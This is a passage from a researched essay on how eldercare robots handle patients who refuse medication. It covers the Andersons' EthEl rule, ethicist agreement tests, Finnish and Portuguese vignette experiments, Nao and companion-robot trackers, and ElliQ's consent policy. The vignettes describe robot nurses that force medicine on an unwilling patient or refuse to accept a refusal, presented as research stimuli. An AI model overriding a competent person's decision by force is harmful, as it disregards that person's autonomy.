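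But none of the ten perceptions records why a patient refused, so a woman whose last tablet made her sick and a man with a lifelong religious objection would both register as "refused medication".

Ranking six actions also requires a rule that never ranks two actions each above the other. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as something that can sort a whole list of actions, but a rule made of separate clauses does not guarantee this. Their later three-clause rule for medication, which Misselhorn set out, can fail when one action is a point better on preventing harm and another is three points better on doing good. The first then ranks higher under the harm clause, and the second ranks higher under the benefit clause. A robot could face this conflict if it had to choose between attending to one resident's mild distress and another's very effective medicine. The conflict could not arise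 in the doctor's dilemma, where the same action prevents the harm and brings the benefit.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes both a simulated and a physical version of the design. A simulation is useful because it can run through an afternoon of refusals without anyone having to wait.

### The imagined robot meets a reluctant patient

In the Andersons' 2010 scenario for an imagined care robot, also called EthEl, the resident did not refuse any medicine. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a more difficult scenario for the same robot.

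In the new version, the robot tells a resident that it is time for medicine to make him more comfortable. He is talking with someone and says he will take it later. The robot accepts this, because respect for his autonomy outweighs a weak duty to do him good, and continues its rounds. Later, it reminds him again, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder. The robot explains why it cannot accept another delay, and when he still doesn't answer, it tells a nurse.

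This robot behaves better than the reminder software's published method would. It treats "later" as a postponement, whereas the software put every answer except agreement in one category. It also explains itself to the resident before reporting him. It still doesn't ask whether he would rather put up with the pain than stop what he is doing, a choice competent adults make fairly often.

### What 123 matching answers measured

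Anderson and Anderson tested four principles that GenEth, their later learning program, produced. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, the doctor's dilemma about a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 matched the principles.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on every question. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, about 85%. The program had learned from 60% of the questions, so matching answers to those mainly show that other ethicists accepted the training judgments. This is still useful, since the Andersons had relied on such agreement in 2006 without testing it.

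The ethicists were unanimous on 17 questions, and a majority sided with the program on each of the other 11. Of the four areas in the test, they disagreed most about the doctor's dilemma. This did not trouble Anderson and Anderson, who thought a machine was less likely to operate in such a sensitive area. However, EthEl's rule came from that dilemma, and EthEl was the first machine they had built to act on an ethical rule.

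The result does not test EthEl, because the later work used a different medication principle, without the old conditions on autonomy. Anderson and Anderson also left time and probability to the part of the system that supplies the duty levels, rather than to the principle. An ethicist could therefore agree with every answer about reminders and still think four o'clock was the wrong time to contact the doctor.

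### A nurse who forces the medicine

Like the ethicists, members of the public judged cases as outsiders in a series of experiments about nurses and robots, reported in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues. The research began with interviews in nine care homes in southern Finland, where an anthropologist read 30 residents aged 69 to 97 a story in which a robot nurse medicates an unwilling patient by force.

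The residents mostly reacted with aversion and fear. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who could still do most things for themselves felt more threatened than those who needed the most care.

They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be any better. Some thought a human would be worse, because a person would be aware of what they were doing. Others said they could at least ask a human for reasons. One 73-year-old woman said a nurse could go back and ask the doctor what the order meant. This suggests judging any reminder robot by whether it gives the patient a useful answer when she asks why it is insisting.

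The team then ran four experiments with a similar story, set in 2035. A doctor tells a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, but the patient refuses. The medicine would help but is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, a human or a robot, then either forces the medicine on the patient or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal. Participants rated the decision on ten items, using a scale from 1 to 7 on which higher scores meant greater approval.

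In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library approved more of nurses who respected the refusal than of those who used force. Approval did not differ significantly between human and robot nurses who respected the refusal, but a robot that used force scored almost a full point lower than a human who did.

The later experiments looked for explanations of this gap:

- With 981 people online, Laakasuo and colleagues described the nurse as either competent or incompetent. The robot that used force scored 0.58 points below the human when both were competent, and 0.68 points below when neither was.
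- With 268 library visitors, they added that the patient either died the next day of a sudden illness or stayed the same. A death lowered the ratings, but the gap between robot and human remained.
- With 500 people online, they made the doctor either a human or an AI. The gap remained in this case too. Participants gave their highest approval to a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor to respect the patient's wishes.

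These results make it unlikely that people object to the robot only because they expect it to do its job badly. They also support the Andersons' decision not to give EthEl any option to use force.

But the story leaves out all of EthEl's options, including a second reminder or a delay, and the doctor already wants the patient to take the medicine. An earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues summarise, is closer to EthEl's task because it included a robot that only repeats its request. People generally found a care robot's violations of autonomy unacceptable, but their ratings varied with the kind of violation and how ill the patient was. The Andersons assumed a similar pattern in their duty levels.

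### A nurse who only refuses to accept the answer

Researchers in Portugal removed the use of force from the story. They recruited 524 adults online, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, and gave each person one of eight versions. In each, a nurse called Lena, who is either a woman or a robot, visits a patient who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. The patient refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the patient's decision or that she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine.

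The table gives the average ratings, again from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Lena respects the refusal | Lena does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People preferred Lena to respect the refusal and found her much warmer when she did, but they thought her slightly less competent and less trustworthy. The difference in trust appeared only when she had stressed the benefits of the medicine. Patients may well want both the warmth of a nurse who respects a refusal and the competence and trustworthiness they see in one who doesn't, so a single approval score is a poor target for designers.

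Participants found the robot's conduct as acceptable as the human's, even when the robot did not accept the refusal, but they held the human more responsible, with an average of 4.44 against 3.30 for the robot. The Finnish experiments had found a gap in acceptability between robot and human in the corresponding condition. The most obvious explanation is that people particularly dislike physical force from a robot, although the two projects also differed in their samples and question wording.

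If people don't hold a machine fully responsible, they will look for someone else to blame when EthEl reports the wrong patient, and the overseer who typed in the figures is an obvious candidate. In the Finnish interviews, two thirds of the residents blamed the doctor or the programmer for what the robot did.

Research on euthanasia also points to the importance of the patient's wishes. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* reports experiments by Laakasuo's team in which people accepted end-of-life decisions less readily from an AI than from a human. The difference disappeared when the patient in the story was awake and had asked to die. A patient who refuses a tablet is also awake and has said what she wants, but granting a request is easier for a machine than deciding whether to override a refusal.

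Imagined cases are good for isolating one factor, such as whether the nurse is a robot, but they are much worse at predicting how a patient will behave. A reader spends a few minutes on Lena's story, with no infection and no robot nearby. Only 11.5% of the people in the Portuguese experiment said they had ever needed home care. The ratings cannot show whether a fourth reminder would persuade a patient or lead her to unplug the machine, and no version of either story included the question of whether the nurse should tell a doctor who did not yet know.

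### Checking the box instead of judging the refusal

Engineers who built medication robots in the same years mostly worked on getting the right tablet to the right person rather than on refusals. In 2016, Schweitzer and Hoerbst programmed a Nao to support the whole medication process, as described in *Robotic Assistance in Medication Management*. They started from a literature review and a physician's advice about what goes wrong for older people at home. Patients take the wrong drug or the wrong dose, cannot open the box, or forget that they have taken a tablet and take another.

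Their Nao stored the patient's prescriptions, which it could import from an electronic health record. It reminded the patient aloud, identified the box she held up, checked for interactions with her other drugs and recorded what she took. Authorised people could read this record and change the prescriptions remotely. These features fill several gaps in EthEl.

The published test concentrated on recognising boxes. Schweitzer and Hoerbst showed the robot 20 boxes, three times each, in several conditions. In daylight, 15 centimetres from the camera, it identified all of them correctly, both by their appearance and by their barcodes. The other conditions separated the two methods:

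| Condition | Recognised by appearance | Recognised by barcode |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, 15 cm from the camera | 100% | 100% |
| Box turned | 98.3% | 26.7% |
| Box moving | 96.7% | 33.3% |

The barcodes failed because Nao's cameras have a fixed focus. Turning or moving the box caused trouble, and an elderly patient with unsteady hands would do both, so recognizing boxes by their appearance was the better choice. However, this worked only for boxes the robot had already learned, and it could not identify a loose pill. Nao also lacked the hardware to help a patient open the packet. Schweitzer and Hoerbst concluded that the platform was promising, but they tested it only in a laboratory and suggested moving to Pepper, a larger robot from the same company.

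Their design keeps a record that an authorised person can check, but it doesn't decide when to notify someone, as EthEl does. A doctor would learn about a refused antibiotic only by checking the record, which might happen that evening or never. The system doesn't send messages without the patient's knowledge, but anyone authorised can see her whole medication history, including refusals too trivial for EthEl to report.

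Liang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Medication adherence management for in-home geriatric care with a companion robot*, used a similar approach with a table-top robot and a small wearable camera. Caregivers create reminders in a phone app, and patients can also set their own by voice. The robot asks about the medicine, looks at it through one of its cameras, and logs the type, dose and time. The caregiver can review the history and step in if something is wrong. The 35 people who tried the system rated its usefulness 8.49 out of 10 on average, but this rating measures their opinion of the product and doesn't show how it should treat a patient who refuses medication.

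Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) argue that ethical requirements vary so much from place to place that each setting may need its own version of the software that governs a robot's conduct. Their design, demonstrated on a simulated elder-care robot, draws on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. It lets someone tune the robot's character to suit its surroundings, so a robot in a hospital could respond to a refusal differently from one in a private home. EthEl's single rule did not allow this. Whoever tunes the character still has to decide how readily the robot should report a patient, and the patient may reasonably want a say in that decision.

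### ElliQ and the question of permission

By 2026, companion robots that keep track of medicines were in ordinary homes. Intuition Robotics makes one, ElliQ, for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp next to a touch screen and uses large language models to converse. According to Berlinger et al., New York State piloted it in 2022, Washington State began a pilot in 2024, and Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, began to pay for it in Washington in 2026.

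The user has more control over ElliQ than EthEl's patients had. If a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees. But if she connects ElliQ to her health professionals, they can set some goals, such as instructions for taking medicine. In its code of ethics, the company promises to share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission".

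Under that policy, the doctor could arrange the noon reminder for the woman with the antibiotic, but whether he heard about her refusal would depend on what she had agreed to share. The Andersons had used a formula to make this decision, while Intuition Robotics settles much of it in a conversation before anyone has refused anything, which is close to what Hooker and Kim recommended. Agreeing in advance is imperfect, because a woman who consents in January to share her medication record may not be thinking about a day in June when she would want to keep a refusal private.

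Under the code, ElliQ should also take account of who else is in the room. Berlinger et al. give the example of not discussing medication while the user has a guest, a situation the 2010 Nao would have handled badly.

ElliQ's ethics are explicit in the sense that the company has written them down and published them. They consist of six general principles, together with internal guidance on the robot's character, which limit what it will do or say. They include no method for scoring a reminder against a notification and no rule for ranking the two. Moor would probably have called a robot built to such guidance an implicit ethical agent. A language model that reasoned from written principles when choosing what to do would be harder to classify.

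The code commits ElliQ to acting in the user's best interest at all times and to making its unprompted recommendations subject to the user's wishes "when possible". These commitments conflict little over most of ElliQ's suggestions, such as a walk or a call to a friend, but they can conflict directly when a user refuses an antibiotic. The code does not specify a number of hours or refusals after which one commitment overrides the other. Ross did not specify when one duty overrides another either, though the Andersons tried to work that out.

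Berlinger et al. based their account on the company's own documents, and two of the seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, including its chief executive. The paper is therefore good evidence of what the developers intended, but finding out how ElliQ responds when someone refuses the same pill for the third time would take observation in people's homes. Berlinger et al. note that nobody yet has long-term data on how older people use AI tools.
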